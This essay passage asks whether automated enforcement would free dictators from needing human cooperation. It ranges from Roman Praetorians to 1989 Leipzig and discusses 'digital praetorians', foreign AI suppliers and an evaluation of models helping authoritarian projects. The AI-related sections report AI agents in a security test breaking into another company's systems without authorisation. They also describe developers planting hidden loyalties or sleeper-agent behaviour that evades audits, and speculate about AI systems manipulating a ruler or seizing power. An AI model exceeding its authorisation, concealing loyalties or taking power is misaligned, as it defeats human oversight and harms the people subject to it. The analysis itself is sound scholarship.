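The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperors from 27 BC. Its men had better pay and shorter service than ordinary legionaries, and they came to expect a large bonus from each new emperor. In AD 41 some of their officers murdered the emperor Caligula. Guardsmen then found his uncle Claudius in the palace and proclaimed him emperor, and he rewarded them with about five years' pay. In 68 one of their commanders promised them 7,500 denarii each to abandon Nero for a rival, Galba. Galba refused to pay, another rival bribed some of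 the guards, and Galba was dead by the following January. In 193 guardsmen killed the emperor Pertinax, who had refused to increase their bonus, and then auctioned the throne. The winner, Didius Julianus, reigned for about nine weeks before an army from the Danube reached Rome and its commander dissolved the Guard.

The Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub, whose troops had once deserted him, looked abroad for loyal men. In the 1240s he bought large numbers of young Turkic slaves, known as Mamluks, and had them trained as cavalry. They had no relatives in Egypt and owed their careers to him. After he died in 1249, his son began to favour his own followers. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the son and took Egypt, which they ruled until 1517.

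Other outsiders have stayed loyal. Caligula also had a corps of German bodyguards, who rampaged through the palace hunting for his killers. In 1974 officers rebelled against Uganda's dictator, Idi Amin, and captured the capital. Amin had recruited heavily from Sudan and Zaire, and units under a Zairian and a Sudanese commander were crucial in defeating the rebels.

Mehrl and Escribà-Folch (2023) tell Amin's story in *The dictator's legionnaires*, a study of autocracies from 1946 to 2010. They compared regimes that recruited foreigners into their armed forces with those that did not, controlling for wealth, military spending, armed conflict and how far one man dominated the regime. In a given year, regimes with foreign recruits had about half the odds of a coup attempt and about 55% lower odds of a mass uprising beginning. The result for uprisings was statistically significant only with these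 controls. Rulers who can afford foreign troops may also be safer for reasons the study did not measure.

Mehrl and Escribà-Folch argue that foreign soldiers depend on the ruler who pays them and have no following of their own with which to seize power. They are also more willing to shoot at local people, which deters protest. In Bahrain in 2011, security forces recruited mostly from Pakistan, Yemen and Jordan led the crackdown on demonstrators.

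The Mamluks also had no local following, but they seized power anyway. The difference may be whether the guards need that particular ruler. Amin's foreign troops had good reason to fear any successor. The Praetorians needed an emperor to pay them, but almost any emperor would do. The Mamluks were strong enough to do without their master's family once his heir had turned against them. An automated guard doesn't need pay or protection from a successor, so a ruler might expect it to be safer than any of these, but the people who maintain it would still have their own interests.

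### Digital praetorians

Gunitsky and Schneier distinguish between watching subordinates and replacing them, and the difference affects how far a ruler escapes dependence. Watching leaves him with the same officials but makes it riskier for them to disobey. Software can flag a change in an official's spending or meetings, whereas a human informant might have a grudge or take a bribe. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, explains that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot see everything they do or believe. AI can merge records once kept in separate systems. A clerk who quietly loses the files of families on a deportation list is much less safe if a program compares the list with the files every night.

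In 2025 Russia's digital development minister told a forum in Moscow that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that autonomous AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. These statements are good evidence of what the two governments want, but much weaker evidence that a government can do without half its civil service.

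Gunitsky and Schneier object that AI systems need a small staff of engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and that the ruler cannot judge the engineers' work. They call these engineers "digital praetorians". The engineers would decide which threats the system flagged and how it presented them. They could also adjust the algorithms that determine whose posts are removed and whom the police arrest, and nobody in the palace would notice.

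In June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his troops towards Moscow, and Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely instead on software that sorts intercepted messages and camera footage. Gunitsky and Schneier suggest that engineers who had struck a deal with a challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours or disable the recognition system. They could help bring down the ruler without attacking him, as the Praetorians did when they deserted Nero.

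Gunitsky cites Russia as evidence that regimes already feel this dependence. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government let technology workers defer conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. When Putin ordered a mobilisation seven months later, IT workers got full waivers. Gunitsky thinks the regime had to be this generous because it could neither know which few engineers it would need nor train replacements quickly.

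This shows that a dictator will pay for skills he can't easily replace, even while he sends other men to the front. But Russia also needed programmers for its banks, telephone networks and factories, so it is hard to tell how much of the generosity was meant for the people who run its surveillance. The engineers got money and safety, but there is no sign that they gained any influence over the war. The generals Svolik describes similarly bargained for their own budgets.

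A disloyal engineer could still do more damage than a disloyal policeman. Trapp could carry out the Józefów massacre without the men who refused, but one engineer with access to the right system might disable it everywhere. Dictators have their security agencies watch each other, and a ruler could likewise have separate teams of engineers check each other's changes, so that sabotage would take a conspiracy. The engineers would also have no troops, so they would struggle to rule in his place. They could betray him to a challenger, but without one they would have little to gain.

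### Suppliers abroad

Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI. Even in China, Gunitsky notes, the leading models come from private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu, not from the party or state agencies. China can at least discipline those companies, but other autocracies will have to rent AI from foreigners. For example, the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the UAE's largest AI project, a data centre in Abu Dhabi, under American law.

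In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The interruption lasted less than a month, and customers could use other companies' models in the meantime. But a dictator whose police and ministries relied on those two models would have lost them because of a decision in Washington that may have had nothing to do with him.

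Gunitsky points out that foreign guards are the oldest protection against coups, and foreign AI suppliers share some of their advantages. A supplier in California has no following in Abu Dhabi, and a local general would find it hard to recruit one for a coup. But a supplier has more power over a ruler who rents an army of machines than over one who hires soldiers. Foreign soldiers are physically present and may stay for the wages if they are ordered home, whereas a company can cut off every machine that relies on its servers at once.

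A ruler could avoid this by using a model that its developer has published for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does. He could run it on his own computers, and no foreign government could withdraw it. He would still need to buy chips and find engineers able to adapt the model to his purposes.

### Seeing and enforcing

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that seeing dissent is different from being able to suppress it. A regime that knows exactly who its opponents are still relies on people to coerce them, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

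Better surveillance might even make a ruler need more of these people. Suppose that informers used to find 5,000 opponents a year, that AI now finds 50,000, and that each arrest takes four officers half a day. The arrests would now take 100,000 days of police work instead of 10,000, which would occupy a force of 2,000 officers full-time for fifty days. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* explains that a system sensitive enough to catch most real opponents also produces false alarms. Some of the 50,000 will therefore be harmless, and the local police may know that.

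The regime could impose some punishments remotely. Chinese courts already stop people who ignore judgments against them from buying air tickets, and a government could also freeze a dissident's bank account. Such penalties take little effort to impose and might deter most people. South Africa's pass laws also worked partly through paperwork, but police still had to remove families who stayed in the city without permission. If thousands of people with frozen accounts gathered outside a ministry, somebody would have to physically remove them.

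Lian makes a strong argument that AI surveillance alone could not free a ruler from dependence on his enforcers. The argument does not apply to a ruler with robots that can make arrests, the scenario that worries Davidson and his co-authors. Until such robots exist, a ruler with excellent surveillance would be in roughly the position of Browning's commander, who could usually find enough willing men but had to worry about giving an order that most would refuse.

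### AI that maintains AI

Gunitsky says that AI systems will need engineers "at least for the foreseeable future", but a prominent AI researcher told him the systems would soon be fully autonomous. Forethought's argument assumes the researcher is right. In one of its scenarios, a leading AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want additional ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. A regime could use such systems to maintain its surveillance and robots, and then dismiss the engineers as it had dismissed the soldiers.

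Having AI systems alter other AI systems, in place of engineers, would remove the digital praetorians, but the ruler would still not understand the systems. If he could not tell whether his engineers were deceiving him, he would find it no easier to tell whether one AI system had altered another as he had asked. He could ask a third system to check, but he would have to trust that one too.

The person best placed to exploit a ruler's ignorance of his AI systems may be the head of the company that built them. In a Forethought paper, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a chief executive who had replaced his staff with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, without any other human having to know. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until one of them ran a country's military robots. Researchers have already demonstrated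 "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act on them. Davidson and his colleagues expect armies to test their systems carefully, but think a hidden loyalty could be very hard to detect if the developer were far ahead of the officials checking its work.

A dictator who bought such an army might not notice the developer's control for years. The robots would pass their tests, arrest his opponents and clear his streets until the developer gave them different orders. In this respect they would be worse than the Praetorian Guard, whose demands for money gave Roman emperors some warning.

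A ruler could protect himself by having the AI systems audited for hidden loyalties. Suppose, for illustration, that each audit has a 60% chance of detecting one. Three independent audits would all miss it only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if the auditors all used the same methods, a loyalty that one missed would probably get past the others too, and the chance that all three missed it would stay close to 40%.

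A dictator could also buy AI systems from several suppliers. The Forethought paper recommends this to democracies, together with a rule that nobody should control enough military AI to stage a coup. But each supplier would then control part of the dictator's forces and could bargain with him, which he had hoped to avoid by replacing his generals.

### AI systems that turn on the ruler

The AI systems might also have aims that nobody intended. Davidson and his co-authors think people who failed to notice this might use these systems to stage a coup. The coup could succeed for a time, until the systems took power for themselves.

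The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that an AI system could take power more easily in a dictatorship than in a democracy. In a democracy it would have to get past courts, parliaments, newspapers and voters, whereas in a dictatorship it would mainly have to learn to manipulate one person. The Roman emperor Tiberius faced a similar danger from Sejanus, the commander of his Praetorian Guard, who made himself essential, is said to have poisoned the emperor's son, and almost became heir. In AD 31 Tiberius discovered that Sejanus was plotting against him and had him killed, with the help of troops Sejanus did not command. A ruler whose information and forces both ran through one AI system might have no such troops.

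AI systems do not reliably obey even the people who build them. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a security test broke into another company's systems without authorisation.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch argues that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" as democracies to losing control of AI that they have built into their basic functions. He compares them to an autocrat who cannot stop the wind from carrying pollution over his borders. The comparison is too strong for most systems in use, since a government can switch off a program but not the wind. It fits better as the state dismisses the people who could do the work without the program. A ruler with no human police, for example, would have to keep using police robots he had begun to distrust or go without police.

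Imperfect obedience might still be good enough for a tyrant. Human soldiers have never been perfectly obedient, and Svolik counts 205 dictators removed by insiders, so machines would not have to be very reliable to do better. But machines would fail differently. A mutiny spreads from one unit to the next, which gives a ruler some time to find loyal troops. If every robot ran the same software, the same fault might appear in all of them at once.

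An AI takeover would end tyranny as defined here, because no person or small group would be in charge. But it would not obviously help the subjects, who would then be ruled by AI they could not remove.

### Machines trained to refuse

If soldiers and officials sometimes refuse terrible orders, developers could try to build the same reluctance into the machines that replace them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Under it, Claude should refuse to help people seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

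In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested how far such principles influence what models do. He wrote 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian regimes. The scenarios included building a mass surveillance system, spreading disinformation, rigging an AI model to hide safety problems from inspectors, and using a company's user data to find and target its critics. In March 2026, he put them to five leading models at six levels of difficulty. The easiest was a plain request, and harder ones used euphemisms, long conversations or documents. At the hardest level, the model received what looked like a routine programming job on software clearly designed for an authoritarian purpose.

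Other AI models scored each response from 1 to 5, and no model judged its own. A score of 4 or 5 meant that the model refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful parts of the request. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every plain request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, complied with half of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. Over several turns of conversation, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted everything, Grok resisted much less, and DeepSeek complied every time.

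All five models carried out almost all of the programming jobs. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude added record-keeping to a system designed to identify a company's critics and give them worse answers. In one of the rare refusals, Claude declined to improve code for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities.

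These results need some caution because Hall had not yet checked the AI judges' scores against human ones, and developers have since released newer models. He also tested the models as an ordinary customer would use them. He points out that such tests cannot show what an official or an executive with special access could make the models do, and would not detect the great power of a company head who could change a model at will.

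The gap between plain requests and programming jobs resembles how readily Milgram's volunteers obeyed when they had only a subsidiary task. A ruler could use the same method on machines by dividing an operation into steps that each look harmless. The jobs Hall set also resemble the work of Gunitsky's digital praetorians. If a model will maintain a repressive system without objecting, the regime needs fewer engineers and is no longer restrained by whatever scruples those engineers had.

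Machines could be a better check than people in one respect. Copies of a model tend to behave alike, so if one robot reliably refused to fire on a crowd, the rest of the army would probably refuse too. But a ruler could buy a different model, just as another clerk can stamp the deportation order in Martin's objection. The variation in Hall's results suggests that a more compliant model would not be hard to find.

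A ruler could also put pressure on the supplier of his AI systems. Early in 2026 Anthropic and the US government fell out over the company's limits on using its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Hegseth's complaint has some merit in a democracy, and Hall takes it seriously. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" might come from an honest official or a censor, and a model often has too little context to distinguish them. If models refused to help with anything that could be misused, they would be useless for most government work, and private companies would be overruling elected governments. Hall still thinks models should at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build.

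Trained refusal also relies on the developer. A company able to make its models refuse a president's illegal orders could use similar methods to make them loyal to the company, and the president might have trouble telling the difference. Refusal protects against a ruler only if people he does not control train it into the model and he cannot remove it later. A dictator with his own copy of a model and competent engineers could remove it by retraining the model.

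### What would still bind a ruler after the transition

Obstacles that could stop a ruler only before automation is complete may prevent a great deal of tyranny, but they do not show that full automation would be insufficient for tyranny.

Several of these dependencies would probably be temporary. Human enforcers would matter until robots could make arrests, and engineers until AI could maintain and retrain itself. Built-in refusals would last until someone removed them. Each of these obstacles makes the transition dangerous for the ruler, because he has to rely on people who can see that he plans to do without them. For example, an engineer building his own replacement has a reason to leave a backdoor in the code.

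China or the United States could build advanced chips and AI models at home, but a small dictatorship may never be able to. Its ruler could automate his whole police force, so that he no longer needed his own people's cooperation, and still depend on a foreign company for new chips and better models, perhaps for as long as he ruled.

Even the ruler of a powerful state would need to know that his machines would do what he wanted, and this problem would return with each new version of the software. Suppose each major update carried a 2% chance of a serious fault or hidden loyalty that his checks missed. After fifty updates, the chance that at least one had got through would be about 64%. He could stop updating the machines, but his opponents would have time to learn their weaknesses. AI may become good enough at checking other AI to make the risk negligible, in which case this constraint would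 disappear too. But nobody yet knows how to give a ruler that assurance, and his life would depend on it.

This uncertainty threatens the ruler much more than it threatens tyranny, because a developer who used its AI systems' hidden loyalty to depose a dictator would take over a working police state and the machines that ran it. The subjects might do better if several independent suppliers could each stop the machines, since the ruler would then have to keep all of them satisfied. Whether this led him to treat his people any better would depend on whether any supplier cared how he treated them.

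## Legitimacy, and regimes that fell while their forces obeyed

A ruler whose machines obeyed every order could still lose power by giving it up. Several governments have given up power while their soldiers and police were still following orders, either by negotiating their way out of office or by letting protesters win. People often say these governments fell because they had lost their legitimacy, meaning that too few people still believed they had the right to rule. If losing legitimacy could by itself bring down a ruler whose forces still obeyed, automating those forces would not make him secure.

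### Whose belief counts

The German sociologist Max Weber studied when people believe a ruler has the right to command, leaving aside whether they should. *Legitimacy in Autocracies*, by the political scientist Johannes Gerschewski, applies this approach to dictatorships. Weber distinguished power from rule. A mugger has power over his victim, who hands over her purse whatever she thinks of him. A judge who fines her also has rule over her, because she accepts that judges may impose fines and feels obliged to pay.

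It is hard to tell from behaviour who believes in a regime, since one man may march in a parade out of devotion and another out of fear for his job. Gerschewski counts only the first as evidence of legitimacy. He cites Lisa Wedeen's study of Syria under Hafez al-Asad, where people behaved as if they revered the president. He is also inclined to count people who have no political opinions and go along with the regime for their careers. This seems too generous, because such people would probably serve the next government just as readily, so their belief is not what keeps this one in power.

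A loss of belief matters only if those who stop believing can act on it. Subjects can strike or protest, enforcers can disobey, and insiders can back a rival. Foreign governments that stop recognising a ruler can refuse him loans and trade. Rulers also need to believe in their own rule, since governments have to justify it to themselves as well as to the public, an idea Gerschewski takes from the political theorist Rodney Barker. Automation could make the beliefs of subjects and enforcers almost irrelevant, but the ruler's own beliefs would matter as much as before.

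### Three pillars, or no alternative

In *The three pillars of stability*, Gerschewski (2013) argues that lasting autocracies rest on legitimation, repression and co-optation. Legitimation keeps ordinary citizens from rebelling. Repression stops opponents from organising, and co-optation uses jobs, contracts and seats in parliament to tie generals and business leaders to the ruler. The three can reinforce one another. For example, a ruler who has bought off potential opposition leaders has fewer people to jail.

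Gerschewski uses "legitimation" to mean winning support, whether for what a regime stands for, such as religion or national pride, or for what it delivers, such as rising incomes and safe streets. But someone can support a government for what it delivers without thinking it has any right to rule. Gerschewski suggests that East Germany's rulers became vulnerable once people judged them by their economic results, and that Tunisians and Egyptians rebelled in 2011 after their governments stopped keeping an implicit bargain of tolerable living standards in return for obedience. Kotkin denies that any such bargain exists, because a dictator who fails to raise living standards does not resign, and nobody can take him to court for it.

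Gerschewski thinks autocrats need legitimation mainly because repression costs too much to work alone for long. He also dismisses the historian Karl Wittfogel's picture of despots who could rule without limit because they controlled the water supply, arguing that modern rulers and their subjects depend on each other much more. Both arguments are reasonable for a dictatorship staffed by people, but automation could undermine them, since it would make repression cheaper and the ruler less dependent on his subjects. A ruler who controlled the machines that produced all the food would be in much the same position as Wittfogel's despots.

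The political scientist Adam Przeworski, who had lived under communist rule in Poland, thought legitimacy mattered less even for ordinary dictatorships. He held that people may put up with a regime they consider illegitimate as long as they see no organised alternative. In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, written soon after Iran's revolution, he argues that losing legitimacy is not enough to bring a regime down, and that there also has to be an open split among the people who run it.

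Przeworski's essay explains how such a split begins. Suppose reform needs the support of six of a dictator's ten ministers. A minister who calls for reform when fewer than five others agree will probably lose his job, or worse. If he stays silent while six others go ahead, he ends up on the losing side. His choice depends less on what he wants than on what he expects the others to do, as with Singh's officers during a coup. Anything that makes all ten expect a split can help cause one. Przeworski's examples are the approaching death of the regime's founder, an economic crisis, foreign pressure and mass unrest. On this account, private disbelief can last for decades without consequences, but a huge demonstration matters because every minister sees it and knows the others have seen it too.

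If regimes depend on people's belief in their legitimacy, a regime with loyal forces should still weaken as that belief declines. If Przeworski is right, it should survive until its leaders see a better alternative and begin to act on it.

### South Africa: surrender without defeat

By 1989 the South African government had largely put down the revolt that began in the black townships in 1984, partly by detaining tens of thousands of people without trial. The armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, had never come close to defeating the army. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk nevertheless legalised the ANC and freed Nelson Mandela after 27 years in prison. Four years of negotiations followed, and the ANC won the election of April 1994 with almost 63% of the vote. The historian Hermann Giliomee called this "surrender without defeat".

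Economic pressure was one reason de Klerk's government agreed to end white rule. In 1985 foreign banks refused to renew their short-term loans to South Africa, and the government had to suspend repayments. The economy grew more slowly than the population during the 1980s, and sanctions made trade and borrowing harder. Employers also needed black workers in the cities. The government could have stayed in power for years, but its position would probably have got worse.

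Afrikaners gave the government most of its support, and many of them were also losing faith in apartheid. Their largest church had long used the Bible to defend it, but stopped doing so in 1986. It is hard to know how much this mattered to de Klerk, who hoped for a permanent share of power for the white minority and did not set out to hand the country over to the ANC.

He did not get that, but he got enough guarantees to make defeat bearable. The interim constitution entitled any party with at least 5% of the seats to join the cabinet, and the National Party's 20% of the vote made de Klerk a deputy president. Civil servants kept their jobs and pensions. Members of the security forces who confessed to political crimes could apply for amnesty.

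De Klerk also answered to white voters. In March 1992 he asked them whether the negotiations should continue, and about 69% said yes. Many of them had felt the effects of sanctions and isolation. A ruler who relied only on machines would not need to consult any such group.

Historians disagree about how loyal the South African forces were. Police and military intelligence officers secretly trained and armed the ANC's rivals during the negotiations, which suggests that parts of the security services had their own policy. In December 1992 de Klerk removed or suspended 23 military officers. Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces, considered leading an armed revolt before deciding to take part in the election. But the army and police as a whole followed de Klerk's orders, and he did not give up power for lack of forces willing to defend him.

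### Spain: the dictator's men vote for an election

Francisco Franco ruled Spain from the end of its civil war in 1939 until he died in November 1975. He had chosen Prince Juan Carlos as his successor, expecting him to preserve the regime. The new king instead appointed Adolfo Suárez, a former head of the regime's only legal party, who proposed a freely elected parliament. In November 1976 Franco's parliament approved the proposal by 425 votes to 59. Suárez's new party won the election in June 1977.

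Przeworski singled out Spain as the country to study, because it became a democracy without a breakdown in its armed forces or even a purge of the political police. The army disliked the changes. When Suárez legalised the Communist Party in April 1977, the navy minister resigned, but the troops stayed in their barracks. In February 1981 civil guards stormed parliament and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. The king, as commander-in-chief, told the army to stay loyal to the constitution, and the military's obedience, which had protected the dictatorship, defeated the coup.

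Historians disagree about whether Suárez and the king chose reform or had little choice. A wave of strikes broke out in 1976, and the opposition could hold large protests, although it was not strong enough to overthrow the government. Many businesspeople wanted Spain to join the European Community, which would not admit a dictatorship. These pressures made it harder to continue the regime without Franco. Yet the members of his parliament could have voted against reform, and they had reasons to think they would be safe if they voted for it. Many expected to have careers in the new system, and an amnesty law passed in 1977 protected officials of the old regime as well as its opponents.

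Spain is harder to explain with the constraint-removal argument than South Africa is, because Juan Carlos, who inherited Franco's powers, did not want to use them as Franco had. An automated army would have obeyed him too, even if he had ordered it to stand aside for an election. But he also needed to win over a country with a large working class and close economic ties to its neighbours, so we cannot tell what he would have done if he had needed nobody's cooperation.

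### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

East Germany's rulers had one of the world's most thorough systems of surveillance. In the autumn of 1989, thousands of people were leaving the country through Hungary, and crowds were gathering in Leipzig every Monday after prayers for peace. In *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, the German historian Hans-Hermann Hertle reconstructs what happened there on 9 October, when the authorities had planned to stop the march.

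The day before, the party leader, Erich Honecker, had telegraphed regional officials to prevent any further "riots" from the outset. The head of the secret police, the Stasi, ordered his staff to carry their weapons at all times. In Leipzig the police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, had about 8,000 men, including police, Stasi units, factory militias and some soldiers. The party also told about 5,000 members and state employees to argue with the demonstrators. If a march formed anyway, the police were to split it up, surround the pieces and arrest the leaders. The authorities openly threatened to use weapons.

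People still came. That afternoon Kurt Masur, the conductor of the city's orchestra, met three local party officials, a churchman and a writer at his home. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), Masur warned that shooting could start a civil war, and by 4.30 p.m. the six had agreed on an appeal for calm. Leipzig radio broadcast it, and clergy read it out in the churches.

The march began between 6.15 and 6.30 p.m. with more than 70,000 people. The police had thought 50,000 possible. Interior Ministry officials in Berlin watched on a silent live television link and could see no way to push so large a crowd off the ring road. At 6.35 Straßenburg got the interior minister to agree that his men should only protect themselves. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party leader in Leipzig, then ordered them not to act unless the marchers attacked. He had telephoned Egon Krenz, the party's security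 chief in Berlin, to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station. By the time Krenz called back, the marchers had already passed the station.

Accounts differ on who made the decision. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*, an account from the museum in the city's former Stasi headquarters, gives the main credit to Hackenberg, who revoked the order himself because nobody could reach Honecker by telephone. Krenz's supporters later credited Krenz. In Hertle's version, officials in Leipzig and at the Interior Ministry backed down together when they saw the size of the crowd.

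It is also disputed whether East Germany's forces were still loyal. Nobody gave an order to shoot in Leipzig, so the forces there never had the chance to disobey one. But only one battalion of the factory militia turned up at full strength. Five other militia companies had between 40% and 58% of their men, and the missing men had stayed at home or changed sides. The Leipzig police reported the next day that most of their men thought police methods could no longer deal with the protests. Even without an open mutiny, the missing militiamen may have influenced the decision not to give the order, as with the garrison whose commander never gives the order because he expects it to refuse.

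An automated force would have turned up in full that evening, and fear of a civil war would not have affected it. Straßenburg might still have hesitated to order an attack on 70,000 peaceful people, but the obstacle would have been his own judgement, not his men's.

### Why East Germany's rulers did not try again

The leadership could still have decided to use force after 9 October. In his longer study, *The Fall of the Wall*, Hertle writes that martial law remained an unspoken option for members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. But the protests grew from 140,000 people in the week of 16 October to 1.4 million in the week that ended on 4 November, and the state was running out of money.

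Since the early 1970s the party had tried to make up for its lack of legitimacy with housing, pensions and consumer goods, and had borrowed from the West to pay for them. In May 1989 its chief planner told colleagues that the debt was rising by 500 million Western marks a month and that the country would be insolvent by 1991. By the end of October, economists thought that living standards would have to fall by 25% to 30%, but feared that the party would lose more of its power if it made such a cut. Their last resort was to ask West Germany for more loans, and West Germany would have been very unlikely to lend to a government that had just shot its own citizens.

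On 6 November 1989 an East German envoy went to Bonn hoping for loans of 12 to 13 billion marks. The next day a West German minister told him the loans depended on the party giving up its monopoly on power and allowing free elections. The Soviet Union, which had once guaranteed the regime's survival, would no longer send troops or money. On 9 November the Berlin Wall opened after a party spokesman misread a new travel rule at a press conference.

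Loss of belief alone does not explain why the East German regime fell when it did. East Germans could watch West German television, and many had probably stopped believing in their government years before 1989. That year, Hungary's open border let them leave and new opposition groups let them organize, while the end of the Soviet guarantee removed the threat that had made both seem hopeless. This fits Przeworski's view better than the idea that a regime's survival depends on public belief.

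Belief within the ruling party seems to have mattered more. Hertle describes its ideology as a hollow shell and its officials as worn down by years of crisis. When the Politburo removed Honecker on 17 October, party members lost faith in the leadership instead of rallying behind his successor. The leaders who could have ordered a massacre no longer had a clear sense of what purpose it would serve.

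### When the forces changed sides

President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines lost control of his forces much more clearly in 1986. He claimed victory in an election that his opponents said he had rigged. On 22 February his defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the deputy chief of staff, Fidel Ramos, rebelled with a few hundred soldiers and shut themselves in two military camps in Manila. Huge crowds surrounded the camps to protect them. Marines in armoured vehicles stopped in front of the crowds, a marine colonel stalled when told to open fire, and a helicopter squadron landed at one of the camps and joined the rebels. Marcos fled on 25 February.

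The revolt was also an insider coup. Enrile's allies had been planning one, and he barricaded himself in because he thought Marcos had discovered the plot. Marcos himself told his chief of staff on live television not to attack, though he may have said it only because he was on camera. So the case supports two explanations, that soldiers would not kill civilians and that they were choosing between two commanders.

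In Tunisia in January 2011, police killed many protesters, but the army did not save President Ben Ali. Later accounts have cast doubt on the popular story that its commander, General Rachid Ammar, refused an order to shoot, because Ben Ali may never have given one. There is better evidence of disobedience in the police. On 14 January, officers from an anti-terrorist unit went to the airport without orders and detained relatives of the president's wife as they tried to leave. Ben Ali flew to Saudi Arabia that evening.

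The best-known comparative study of such cases is *Why Civil Resistance Works*, by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth (2008), which covers major violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They reported that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. One reason they gave is that soldiers are more willing to change sides when the crowd is unarmed. According to Levine's summary of the book that grew out of the article, 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns produced defections in the security forces. Larger movements are more likely to include people with relatives or friends among the police.

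Chenoweth and Stephan have corrected the book since it came out, most recently in a 2026 erratum. Other researchers have pointed out that many of the campaigns they counted as nonviolent included riots, and that their list may miss movements that governments crushed early. Chenoweth has also found that nonviolent campaigns became much less successful after 2010.

A simple comparison of the figures could also greatly overstate how much defections help campaigns succeed. Officers like to join the winning side, so some defect because a campaign is already succeeding. The true effect could still be large, and if so, robots that never defect would remove one of the main ways in which unarmed people have brought down dictators. Campaigns that could cut off income the regime needed, as in South Africa, would still have a chance.

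### Conceding from strength

In the cases where forces stayed loyal, rulers yielded to pressure. The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong think that some rulers yield when they could easily have carried on. In *The Strength to Concede* (2013), they point out that democracy requires a ruling party to hold free elections but not to lose them. A party with money, organisation and a record of economic growth may expect to keep winning. Their examples are Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia, where ruling parties "conceded democracy without conceding power", as they wrote in *The American Prospect* (2012).

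They expect this to happen when a strong party has passed its peak and received a clear warning, such as a bad election result or a wave of protest. In an invented example, continued dictatorship is worth 100 to the party, winning free elections 60, losing them safely 20, and being overthrown minus 50. If the party has a 70% chance of winning, conceding is worth 48 (0.7 × 60 plus 0.3 × 20). If it has a 60% chance of surviving as a dictatorship, holding on is worth 40 (0.6 × 100 minus 0.4 × 50), so it should concede. If it waits until its chance of winning has fallen to 30%, conceding is worth only 32, so it does best to concede while it is still popular.

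Taiwan fits this well. Its ruling party ended martial law in 1987, President Lee Teng-hui won the first direct presidential election in 1996, and the party held the presidency until 2000. Lee seems to be an autocrat who democratised and then stayed in office by winning a competitive election, though Przeworski (2022), in *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, knew of no such case. South Korea is less clear. Its rulers conceded in June 1987 after weeks of mass protest, and their candidate won with 37% of the vote because two opposition leaders ran against each other. Indonesia's government gave way during an economic collapse that had already forced out Suharto, its ruler for three decades. It is hard to call that a concession from strength, even though his party went on to share power.

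Przeworski's early essay helps explain why such concessions are uncommon. Under democracy nobody can promise a ruler that he will not lose, and officials used to command dislike this uncertainty even when little is at stake. In 1965 Poland's communist government let villagers replace candidates for their local councils. Przeworski, who helped study the results, found that party membership was almost the same among the replacements as among the people they replaced, yet the leadership still could not tolerate the experiment.

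A democratic opposition can offer rules that limit how badly the old rulers may lose. In the early twentieth century, Sweden's Conservatives accepted a wider right to vote in return for proportional representation, which they expected to stop their opponents from winning a majority. South Africa's guaranteed cabinet seats served a similar purpose.

### What an automated ruler would still face

If their forces were mostly loyal, South Africa and East Germany show that obedient enforcers are not enough to keep a regime in power. They do not show that a regime could still fall if it needed no human cooperation at all. Both governments had enough force but ran short of other cooperation they needed. South Africa's depended on workers and lenders, and East Germany's on lenders and an enthusiastic party.

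If machines did the work, a ruler would have much less economic reason to yield. He would not need to keep workers in the cities, and a strike could not hurt him. He might still need foreign loans or imported chips, especially if his country were small. Repression would also do him less economic harm. Hertle judged that violence would have ruined East Germany's last chance of Western credit, but a ruler who produced what he needed at home would not need such credit.

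Automation would also weaken the reasons for conceding from strength. In the invented example, a party concedes because it has only a 60% chance of surviving as a dictatorship. If an automated army raised this to 95%, holding on would be worth 92.5, nearly twice as much as conceding. Strikes would be harmless and police could clear away any protest, so a ruler might have no reason to worry even if he knew his people hated him. Automation would therefore remove many of the warnings that Slater and Wong think prompt parties to act.

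Rulers would still have some reasons to yield. One could lose faith in what he was doing, as many East German officials had. An heir could have different aims from the founder, as Juan Carlos did. An old ruler who feared his deputies might prefer retirement to a fight, if anyone could credibly promise him safety. But these reasons all depend on the character and circumstances of very few people. By contrast, reform in Spain needed a two-thirds majority in Franco's parliament, and de Klerk consulted nearly three million white voters. With fewer people involved, there would be fewer to push for a change as well as fewer to obstruct it.

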